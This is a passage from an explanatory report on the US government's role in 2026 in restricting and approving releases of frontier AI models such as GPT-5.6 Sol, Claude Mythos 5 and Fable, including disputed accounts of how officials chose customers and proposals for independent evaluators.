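OpenAI was the next company to negotiate a release. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model, only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI wrote that officials had asked for the limited release, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers and defenders. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had individually approved about 20 partners. Also on 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies.

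| From | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Glasswing members | Not yet on sale |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet on sale |
| 26 June | Nobody | Over 100 US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | General release | Approved organisations | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | General release | Approved organisations | General release |

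Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began the general release of Sol on 9 July after the administration approved it. OpenAI had agreed to the limited launch voluntarily, but its main rival's best public model had by then been off the market for two weeks, which would have given any company a strong reason to agree. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were choosing who got new models company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

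CNBC reported in mid-July that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One anonymous source said future launches would need explicit government approval for each partner. Another described a role for Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws, in choosing who got access. A White House official denied this and told CNBC that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

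The accounts are hard to reconcile, but the denial fits poorly with the Sol launch, which OpenAI says it limited at the government's request. CNBC's report coincided with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the action against Fable a month earlier, warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it burdened itself with rules that other countries ignored.

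Amodei supports giving the government power to block dangerous releases, but wants the law to set clear standards, require outside assessments and protect against political favouritism. In September he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks as models reached new levels of ability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the power to halt AI systems. Evaluators who already knew Fable's safeguards could have told officials within hours how serious Amazon's finding was, if the companies had given them enough access and independence.

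Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and by October Amazon was offering its cloud customers Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable. OpenAI released Astra in September with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. Hua, writing in November, knew of no other model that had disappeared the way Fable had.

By then the government seemed to have a smaller role in choosing customers than CNBC's sources had predicted. Under Anthropic's October programme for Mythos, officials' only stated role was to review applications for the highest tier. They may still have influenced other decisions privately. Neither the companies nor the government has published a list of the releases that officials delayed or the customers they turned down.
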